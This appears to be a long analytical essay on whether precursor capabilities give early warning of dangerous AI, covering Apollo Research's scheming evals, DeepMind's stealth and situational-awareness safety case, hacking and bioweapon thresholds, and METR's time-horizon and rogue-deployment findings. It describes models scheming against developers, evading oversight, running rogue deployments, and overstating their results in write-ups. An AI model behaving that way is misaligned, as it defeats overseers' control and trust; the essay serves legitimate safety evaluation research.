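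Even so, the question would on average close only about 5% of the gap between them, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% after one answer to a good question and to 0.4% after the other. The institute also acknowledges that it doesn't know how strongly the signs are correlated.

### How often a sign will be informative

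A sign can have an enormous likelihood ratio and still be of little use if it almost never appears. The institute therefore ranks questions by their value of information, which takes into account the probability of each answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected reduction in uncertainty:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the starting estimate, q is the probability that the sign appears, p₁ is the estimate after it appears, and p₀ is the estimate after it fails to appear. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits and is greatest when x is 50%.

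In the worked example, checking for the precursor removes about 10% of the initial uncertainty on average. Checking for the trigger removes about 18%, although only 2% of models show it. If the precursor test misses the ability one time in five, it removes less than 5%.

The trigger is more informative overall, but a developer may care less about the average reduction than about one particular decision. Suppose the developer will release a model only if the risk is below 1%. No model qualifies at the starting estimate of 5%. A perfect check for the precursor would clear the 38% of models that lack it. A check for the trigger would clear none, because a model without the trigger still has a 3.6% risk. The imperfect precursor test would clear none either.

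Choosing informative signs is difficult even for AI models. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket and asked them to propose earlier events that would help answer each one. They measured how far the market price moved when each event's outcome became known. For the best three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the average movement was 0.013 to 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 at a randomly chosen time and 0.129 at the best time in hindsight. Dai and colleagues have not tested the stronger models released since.

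Small differences in a sign's wording could greatly change how informative it was. One question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed watching for police to identify or arrest a suspect, and the arrests produced an update of 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's version also required a charge. The charges came four days after the arrests, when the market had already reacted, and the update was only 0.002 bits. An AI developer that waits for formal confirmation of a dangerous ability could likewise choose a sign that appears after most of the useful information has arrived.

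### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

To measure a medical test's sensitivity, researchers compare its results with those of a gold standard, a test defined as always correct. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* notes that some conditions have no gold standard. The problem is worse for AI catastrophes. Nobody has a set of models that caused one and a matching set that didn't, so nobody can count how often a precursor appeared in each. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming declined to put numbers on its evidence.

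Asking forecasters doesn't solve this. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, whereas their questions extend to 2100. They also don't know whether people can accurately predict how one event would change their view of another. Many participants at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, for example by giving extinction together with a particular sign a higher probability than extinction overall. Between the two surveys, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk.

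Researchers can check some of this by asking participants again in 2030, as McCaslin and colleagues propose, to see whether they changed their minds as they predicted. The institute also repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests may help separate genuine updates from noise. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends having top forecasters predict one another's judgements, so that researchers can score them without waiting for the outcome. But a forecaster could score well by sharing everyone else's mistakes.

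The main reply to the objection is that a safety policy relies on such probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, will accept a risk of at most 0.5%, and releases the model because it failed a precursor test that 40% of safe models fail. The release meets the company's limit only if fewer than about 4% of dangerous models would fail the same test. Once that figure is written down, a critic who thinks it is 20% can dispute it directly.

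Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the problem. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* observes that people who confidently dismiss AI risk must believe either that it is negligible or that we should ignore it even though it isn't. *Big bang, low bar* argues that when the stakes are this high, the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low. A rough estimate may clear that bar even if it is far too imprecise to justify a release.

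I think the reply is right about policies that weigh risks against benefits. But a release shows only that the company is acting as if the risk were below some limit, and a company that follows a fixed rule may have no such limit in mind. Writing down an assumption also doesn't make it accurate.

Two groups that agree about a sign might still disagree about what to do. Suppose both accept a 0.5% limit on risk and agree that the precursor's absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05. A group that initially put the risk at 17% would still estimate it at about 1% after learning that the precursor was absent, and would refuse to release the model. A group that initially put the risk at 0.25% would have released the model before anyone ran the test.

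## Have proposed precursors proved necessary and early?

If a precursor is absent and no disaster follows, that is little evidence that the precursor is necessary, since there would probably have been no disaster anyway. Researchers can only really test the claim when the danger arrives, by checking whether the precursor came first. They have no AI catastrophes to check, so they use stand-ins, such as tests of the dangerous behaviour itself or cases from other fields. When a danger appears without warning, the precursor may not have been necessary, it may have appeared too late to be useful, or the test may have missed it. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

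### Apollo Research's back-test

Apollo Research, whose staff had earlier proposed building safety policies around precursors, reviewed some of its own precursor tests in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). The tests dated from May 2024 and were meant to give early warning of scheming. Apollo never published them, but relied on them when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

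The tests covered reasoning about oneself and theory of mind (keeping track of what someone else knows), which the evaluators regarded as necessary components of scheming. In one self-reasoning task, a model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbles the word. The model has to notice this and edit the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, the model orders supplies for a gender-reveal party and has to keep the doctor's result hidden from the expectant parent who asked for help.

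In December 2024 Apollo Research published tests of scheming itself. The evaluators gave a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else, and checked whether it deceived or subverted them to pursue the goal. They could then compare these results with those of the earlier tests to see whether the earlier tests would have given warning.

They ran 22 models on every test, 100 times each. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the easier versions gave more hints. In the filter task, for instance, the easy version named the file that listed the forbidden words, and the hard version gave no hint.

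The evaluators first checked whether scores fell as the tasks got harder. From the easy to the medium versions, scores fell in 75.9% of the precursor comparisons and rose in 8.3%. In the scheming comparisons, they fell in 55.3% and rose in 7.9%. Far more scores stayed the same between medium and hard, because many models scored zero on both.

They also compared the scores with an index of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Only the first was statistically significant. (With 22 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.423 to pass the usual 5% test, so the second narrowly missed.)

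These two correlations with general capability don't show how well the precursors predict scheming. They are compatible with a correlation between the two sets of tests anywhere from −0.19 to 0.86. If general capability were all the two sets shared, the correlation would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, and precursor scores would account for only 11% of the variation in scheming scores. The precursor tests may largely have measured how capable a model was, which evaluators could have learned from an ordinary benchmark.

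The most direct analysis of whether the precursors are necessary used pairs of thresholds, one for the precursors and one for scheming. The evaluators looked for misses, meaning models that scored below the first threshold but above the second. They hoped to conclude, for example, that no model scoring under 0.3 on the precursors scores over 0.1 on scheming. They tried ten thresholds for each set of tests, giving 100 pairs at each difficulty level.

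Some pairs had few misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, a rule about models that score above 0.85 on scheming will almost always hold, because few models score that high. Many pairs produced misses when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, which is where the evaluators had hoped to find reliable pairs. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses. Even a pair without misses would have been weak evidence, because the evaluators could identify it only after seeing the results.

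The evaluators also fitted a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but the fit was poor. Easy precursor tests predicted easy scheming tests better than medium and hard precursor tests predicted scheming tests of the same difficulty. The evaluators concluded that the easy precursor tests were somewhat useful and the hard ones were neutral or misleading.

A precursor can still be necessary even if it predicts scheming scores poorly. Suppose precursor scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each model's scheming score is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to its precursor score. No model does better at scheming than at the precursor, so the precursor looks perfectly necessary. But a straight line accounts for only 43% of the variation in scheming scores, because models with high precursor scores differ so much in how well they scheme. Only models that scheme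 well despite low precursor scores count against necessity.

Apollo Research blames the design of the hard tests for the failure. Most of them depend on one unexpected insight, such as noticing that something is altering the model's own output. Such interference almost never happens in ordinary use, so even very capable models often don't check for it, and they score zero. On the easy and medium versions, models mostly scored higher on the precursors than on scheming, as they should if the precursors come first, but on the hard versions they did not.

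If this explanation is right, a model could fail the test despite being able to reason about itself, so the misses don't show that models can scheme without that ability. "Easy" also meant different things in the two sets of tests. In the easy and medium scheming tests, the model is told to ask whether its goals match its developers', so it has less to work out on its own.

Apollo Research describes this as a small piece of evidence and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. The analysis is less rigorous than a published paper, both sets of tests have flaws, and other precursor tests may work better. The scheming tests also partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, not only whether it can, so a model that could scheme but didn't would make the precursor tests appear to have given a false alarm. This might explain a weak correlation between the two sets of tests, but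 not cases where a model schemed without any warning from the precursor tests.

The back-test provides little evidence about lead time because the evaluators compared scores, not the dates on which successive models first passed each test. It is therefore unclear whether the precursors would have given months of warning or none. The back-test also can't distinguish Barnett and Thiergart's scenario of a danger that closely follows its precursor from their scenario of one that arrives with it. Apollo Research recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly where possible.

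### Google DeepMind's two requirements

Apollo Research questioned its tests but not the claim that scheming requires the abilities they measured. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned both its tests and its claim about which abilities are required. The safety case's argument is valid, since a model that lacks either top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness can't cause severe harm if such harm requires both. But according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind gives too little evidence that severe harm requires both abilities, or that the model lacks one of them.

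The requirement for exceptional stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling and concluded that the argument was an intuitive analogy. The analogy also depends on companies watching AI agents at least as closely as they watch people. Google DeepMind itself lists reasons to doubt that they will, such as the cost of oversight and the volume of code that AI can produce.

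The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth, and chose two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases the staff had access to a powerful system and the usual controls failed, without anyone having to hide anything.

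Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Only the CrowdStrike accident met that definition. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

A more serious difficulty is that Google DeepMind was worried about a model that causes harm deliberately, so whether an accident can refute its argument depends on how one reads the claim. The headline claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood this wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. An accident is a fair counterexample to that, because a model that writes software could send out a faulty update as CrowdStrike's engineers did, without stealth or awareness of its situation.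 The supporting premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm is also false as written.

But most of the safety case concerns a narrower claim, that a model needs these abilities to cause severe harm *by scheming*. An accident involves no scheming, so it can't be a counterexample, though it can still be evidence against the claim. The people and programs that check a software update examine the update, not its author's motives. If they let through a destructive update that was a mistake, they might well have let through the same update from a saboteur.

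However, judging by accidents overestimates what a saboteur could do, because accidents are rare failures among a vast number of changes. A saboteur can't count on getting a harmful change through. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of exposing the saboteur, who otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before exposure is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%. To improve those odds, the saboteur would have to conceal the attempts, which is a form of stealth, or know more about the system, which is a form of situational awareness. An AI may need less of either than a person would, since it could act faster and have more opportunities, as Google DeepMind acknowledges.

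The accidents therefore don't refute the claim that scheming takes some stealth and some awareness, which is nearly true by definition. But they weaken the case for setting the threshold at the level of the most skilled humans. Deliberate harm by someone of ordinary skill would test that threshold better. The reviewers briefly mention a possible example at the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's concealed, unauthorised bets cost the bank billions of euros. The trader needed stealth, but it isn't obvious that he needed to be stealthier than almost everyone else.

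The reviewers also object that, even when harm is deliberate, the software and people around a model can supply part of what it lacks. For example, its instructions might include details of its deployment that it could never have discovered. Planning harm may still require that information, but the model doesn't need the ability to find it. The reviewers' own description of the working system has eleven components, including memory, tools and human reviewers. A requirement can therefore be necessary for the whole system but not for the model, which is all that Google DeepMind's tests examine.

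### How far the test results reach

The reviewers also graded the evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities, in effect judging likelihood ratios in words:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
| --- | --- |
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
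| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on the broad claims, which are weakly supported. In nine of the eleven tests for situational awareness, a model has to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. These tests are much like Apollo Research's filter task, which came from an earlier Google DeepMind study. If models fail them all because they overlook the same thing, nine failures may be little more informative than one. A model that understands its situation might also fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly.

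The evidence on stealth is uneven too. The reviewers thought only two of the five tests gave meaningful support. A third requires a long series of decisions, so poor results on it could reflect bad planning as easily as a lack of stealth. The other two partly measured things other than stealth, such as persuasion.

Google DeepMind intended the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers object that the company would be working during that time to improve some of the abilities being tested, because a model that understands its situation is a more useful assistant. Evaluators would then have to hope that these abilities grew slowly enough for the next test to catch them.

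Google DeepMind has since adopted a lower threshold. In its April 2026 framework, the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness requires only enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". The company describes this level as a baseline above which risks from misalignment may begin to arise. The claim that a scheming model needs at least this much stealth is easier to defend than the earlier claim, but models will also reach this level sooner, when they may still be far from dangerous.

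### Israel's condition for war in 1973

To check whether such a bar is in the right place, people would need a case in which the harm occurred, and there is one in military intelligence. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had not mobilised its reserves in time. Israeli military intelligence had considered war unlikely because it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the advanced aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This assumption later became known as "the conception". INSS, an Israeli research institute, quotes the analyst David Makovsky's summary that Egypt, without deep bombing, "would not start a war it could not win".

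The reasoning was valid. If Egypt would attack only with these weapons and didn't have them, it would not attack. If Syria would attack only alongside Egypt, Syria would not attack either. But both conclusions relied on the premise that Egypt would attack only with the weapons. That premise was false, so Israel's reason for confidence about both countries was unsound.

The premise was false because Egypt had found a way to fight without the weapons. Its president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on a limited war that he hoped would force negotiations. The army would cross the Suez Canal and hold some territory, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, by a former director of Israel's foreign intelligence service, quotes Sadat telling Soviet leaders in November 1971 that Egypt needed a limited military operation for the sake of a peaceful solution. By the eve of the war,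 according to this account, the first objective was to advance only ten kilometres beyond the canal.

Egypt may well have needed long-range weapons for the large war that Israeli analysts had in mind, but it didn't need them for the small one. In terms of the earlier formula, the analysts had a low estimate of P(N), the probability that Egypt had the precursor, but overlooked u, the probability of a route that didn't need it.

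The absence of the weapons is less certain. The former director writes that in 1972 and 1973 the service's best sources supplied hundreds of reports on how Egypt and Syria were equipping their armies and meeting the "pre-requisites" for war. Egypt's new equipment included long-range bombers and Scud missiles. If this account is right, the precursor had appeared and the analysts failed to recognise it. But the former director is an interested witness who worked for the service in 1973 and wrote to defend its record.

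An intelligence report in the Israel State Archives, from the last days before the war, suggests the opposite. The source said that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would not be used in an attack. Both accounts could be true if the missiles had arrived but weren't ready. In that case, whether the precursor was present depends on whether it meant having the missiles or being able to fire them. The same source also described Egypt's preparations for war, so the report pointed to a coming attack without operational missiles, which the assumption had ruled out.

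Earlier alarms that passed without a war seemed to confirm the assumption but were a poor test of it, because Egypt might have stayed at peace for many other reasons. Evidence that Egypt was preparing to attack should have counted for more. According to ICT, the foreign intelligence service's top sources gave 23 unequivocal warnings between mid-July and the outbreak of war. Military intelligence could have treated these as evidence that Egypt had another route to war.

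Historians disagree about how much the false premise affected the outcome. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders, and that they held back from mobilising the reserves or striking first because of a political decision made long before. If that is right, better intelligence might not have changed what Israel did, though the premise would still have been wrong.

The Israeli analysts also faced an opponent who could adapt. Egypt lacked certain weapons, so it had a reason to look for a plan that didn't need them. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can similarly look for ways around whatever the model does badly. A claim that such a person needs a particular ability is therefore less reliable than a claim about what a physical process requires, because a physical process doesn't adapt.

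### Hacking milestones before Claude Mythos Preview

In hacking, the warning signs came first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company initially restricted it to selected organisations. Evaluators had seen AI models pass easier tests for years. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump.

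| Date | What models could do |
| --- | --- |
| About April 2024 | The best models barely complete beginner-level tasks |
| Before April 2025 | No model can complete an expert-level task |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, which averages 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes 73% of expert-level tasks, averages 22 of the 32 steps and finishes the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts |

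These milestones are good candidates for necessary precursors because the harder test includes much of what the easier ones measure. A model can't carry out a chain of 32 steps if it can't carry out the individual steps. But it may not need to reach expert level on isolated tasks first, since an attack on a badly defended network might consist of many fairly simple steps.

The tests mostly detected the progress, but they had gaps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that an attacker must be able to find a flaw in software and develop an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of the flaw. Evaluators had about fifteen useful benchmarks for exploits, but several were nearly saturated by the time Mythos Preview appeared. This made Mythos Preview hard to distinguish from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 until evaluators used newer, harder benchmarks. No benchmark for finding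 flaws in source code still separated the best models.

Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had given companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so they may have found more flaws because they looked harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clear advance was in developing exploits.

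One would expect this of a danger with two requirements. The ability to find flaws came early but wasn't enough for an attack, so people who watched only that ability could have worried for a long time without knowing when to act. The ability to develop reliable exploits came later and then improved suddenly, so watching only for that would have left less time to prepare.

Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, so progress may have been speeding up more generally. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that the warning signs in hacking were relatively clear but the date was hard to predict.

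The milestones came before the stronger abilities, but it is less clear whether they came before the danger. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The case is good evidence that success on easier tests can predict success on harder ones, but weaker evidence that success on either can predict a catastrophe.

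A failed test also gave little lasting reassurance. In its first evaluation, the institute reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation involving ordinary computers. Epoch AI notes that the version companies received in April completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's tests.

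SecureBio expects precursors to be less useful in biology. A model can attack a computer network directly, but someone who wants to use a pathogen has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. The danger is therefore likely to grow gradually as models help with more of the process, with no obvious starting point. Even if all the signs appeared in the right order, evaluators could disagree about which one mattered.

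Even in hacking, where the signs were clearer, a company that relied on the trend would have had too little time to prepare. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the trend implied that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in about November 2026. A company that began ten months of work on safeguards in January to be ready by then would have been only about three months into the work when the model arrived.

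## What follows when a precursor has appeared but danger is not shown

Once a model has a precursor, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability, but nobody has shown that it is dangerous either. Evaluators have lost their rule-out result, meaning one strong enough to show that a dangerous capability is absent. They don't yet have a rule-in result, which would be strong enough to show that it is present. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". (In the earlier worked example, a model with the precursor had a 7.9% chance of being dangerous, which is too high to ignore and far too low to count as proof.)

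Models also enter this zone when a test becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes one model from another. Either way, the developer has to decide what to do with a finished model. Anthropic has faced this decision over both biological weapons and automated AI research, and handled the two cases differently.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. Anthropic designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had this capability. Its policy didn't require the company to do so, because the protections applied to any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far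 below that level of capability.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a written trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those with Opus 4 scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a score five times the baseline would indicate significant additional risk.

Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out the risk, though it could have treated 2.53, about half the threshold, as a pass. It pointed to the model's growing knowledge and abilities in this area. It also acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, so even a score well below the threshold left room for error.

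Anthropic had started preparing before it had this result. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but that the company expected later models to be more likely to need them. Starting early gave it time to develop and test the safeguards before anyone could say they were necessary.

The safeguards were also fairly narrow. Automatic classifiers checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked help with extended work on a weapon. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers storing them. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions,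 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

By choosing ASL-3, Anthropic avoided having to show that Opus 4 couldn't help a novice. It still needed an inability argument for a higher threshold, to rule out the need for even stronger protections. That argument would be harder to make for a more capable successor.

### Was the evidence good enough?

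In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. They noticed that Anthropic's threshold of five times a 25% baseline came to 125%, and that Anthropic had not explained whether a score could exceed 100%. If it couldn't, the largest possible uplift was four times, and no model could have reached the threshold. The trial could then have ruled out the danger or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the danger was present.

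Outsiders also could not tell what the scores meant, because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme. Secrecy may stop some dangerous information from spreading, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the omissions, since publishing the range of possible scores would give a terrorist little help.

A different problem with the published benchmarks was that models had reached or passed expert level on most of them. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was by far the most informative, because its troubleshooting questions are so hard that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But like Righetti, they thought that only a poor score on such tests would be informative, and that a good score was highly ambiguous.

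Even so, they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision. The tests were weak evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon, but they covered enough of the process to make the risk plausible, which was all Anthropic's rule required. The tests would not have justified the same decision under a rule that required proof.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in 2025, when it treated models as having reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* quotes this wording as an example of companies arguing about definitions after the line has been crossed. That criticism seems unfair here, since OpenAI applied the threshold's safeguards without waiting for the question to be settled.

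The essay's complaint about chemical weapons is stronger. Anthropic's threshold explicitly covered chemical weapons, but the company said it focused mainly on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. If nobody seriously tests whether models can help with chemical weapons, nobody can rule it out, yet no company seems to treat this uncertainty as a reason to act. One reader replied that advice cannot replace controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and practical skill, which is itself an inability argument. Another reader disputed how expensive the equipment would be.

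### Thresholds for known and novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic had separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it concluded that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, and it introduced protective measures for both. Anthropic had earlier been unable to rule out the danger from known weapons, and now it said the model met that threshold. For novel weapons, it was again acting before it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

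It is hard to show that a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2, because evaluators can't ethically test the whole process of developing a new weapon, and one missing step is enough to argue that the model falls short. Even honest evaluators will therefore tend to report that the threshold has not been crossed. The company may add safeguards anyway, but it is free to decide differently next time.

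One proposed remedy is to keep these thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something evaluators can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish a task or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. A developer might commit to tightening its safeguards if a model halved the time trained biologists needed for a difficult design task. These levels would differ from Pistillo's zones, described earlier, by marking how much an obstacle has shrunk rather than which skills a model has.

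This would make it harder for a company to reinterpret an awkward result afterwards, and one missing step would no longer justify doing nothing. But someone still has to choose the levels, and halving the time is as arbitrary a level as a fivefold uplift. Halving the time also matters only if time is what holds attackers back. If the obstacle is access to materials, a model could pass several warning levels without making an attack much more likely.

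### Time horizons as a reason for reassurance

For a while, AI evaluators relied on the fact that models could complete only short tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself and keeps running outside human control. METR drew on this conclusion again later that year when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it estimated at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

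This kind of inability argument comes with a forecast. Automating research takes long projects, and a model that fails half of all three-hour tasks is unlikely to manage them. If time horizons also grow at a steady pace, evaluators can estimate how long the reassurance will last:

lead time = T × log₂(H / h)

Here h is the current time horizon, H is the horizon at which the danger begins, and T is the time horizons take to double. Nobody knows the true value of H, but suppose it is 160 hours, or four working weeks, and T is four months. If h is 2 hours 42 minutes, the danger would be almost two years away. The range in METR's estimate of h alone would move that date by about nine months.

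The forecast also assumes that nothing else changes. METR found that OpenAI had made no changes critical to these risks in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. METR needed confidential information from OpenAI for its assessment, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

A year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave new METR figures showing that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour horizon is ten times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed. With the same invented value of H, the lead time would now be about nine months.

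METR had changed its view of the second risk sooner. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment METR carried out with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

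This doesn't show that METR was wrong in 2025, because its claim covered only incremental development, and a small rogue deployment inside a company is easier to achieve than survival outside one. But its reassurance no longer held after about a year.

### When the tests run out

When Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy in February 2026, the company relied instead on the survey of 16 staff described earlier, who concluded that the model could not replace an entry-level colleague. According to a reader's comment on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, only eleven initially said no, while five said yes or probably. Anthropic then followed up with only the five. If staff had misunderstood the question in both directions, this would have corrected the mistakes that made the model look dangerous but not the ones that made it look safe.

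METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

That last objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic asked whether a model could replace a person. But if a hundred researchers each get twice as much done with AI, research may speed up a great deal without AI replacing any of them. So even a unanimous no to Anthropic's question wouldn't rule out dangerous acceleration.

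### Strong engineers, weaker researchers

Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method. A test of originality is hard to reuse because later models may learn the answer during training.

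In METR's new tests, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This is harder for choices such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

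In the earlier graph of abilities, these models have the engineering ability, but their research judgement still looks weak. That is a good reason to doubt that they could run a research programme alone. It is much weaker evidence that they can't accelerate one, because people can supply the judgement. An AI that carries out a researcher's ideas in a day instead of a month could greatly speed up the work even if its own ideas were poor.

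### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

By 2026, Anthropic's policy included two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is for a model to stand in for all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for the second. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

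In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

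METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

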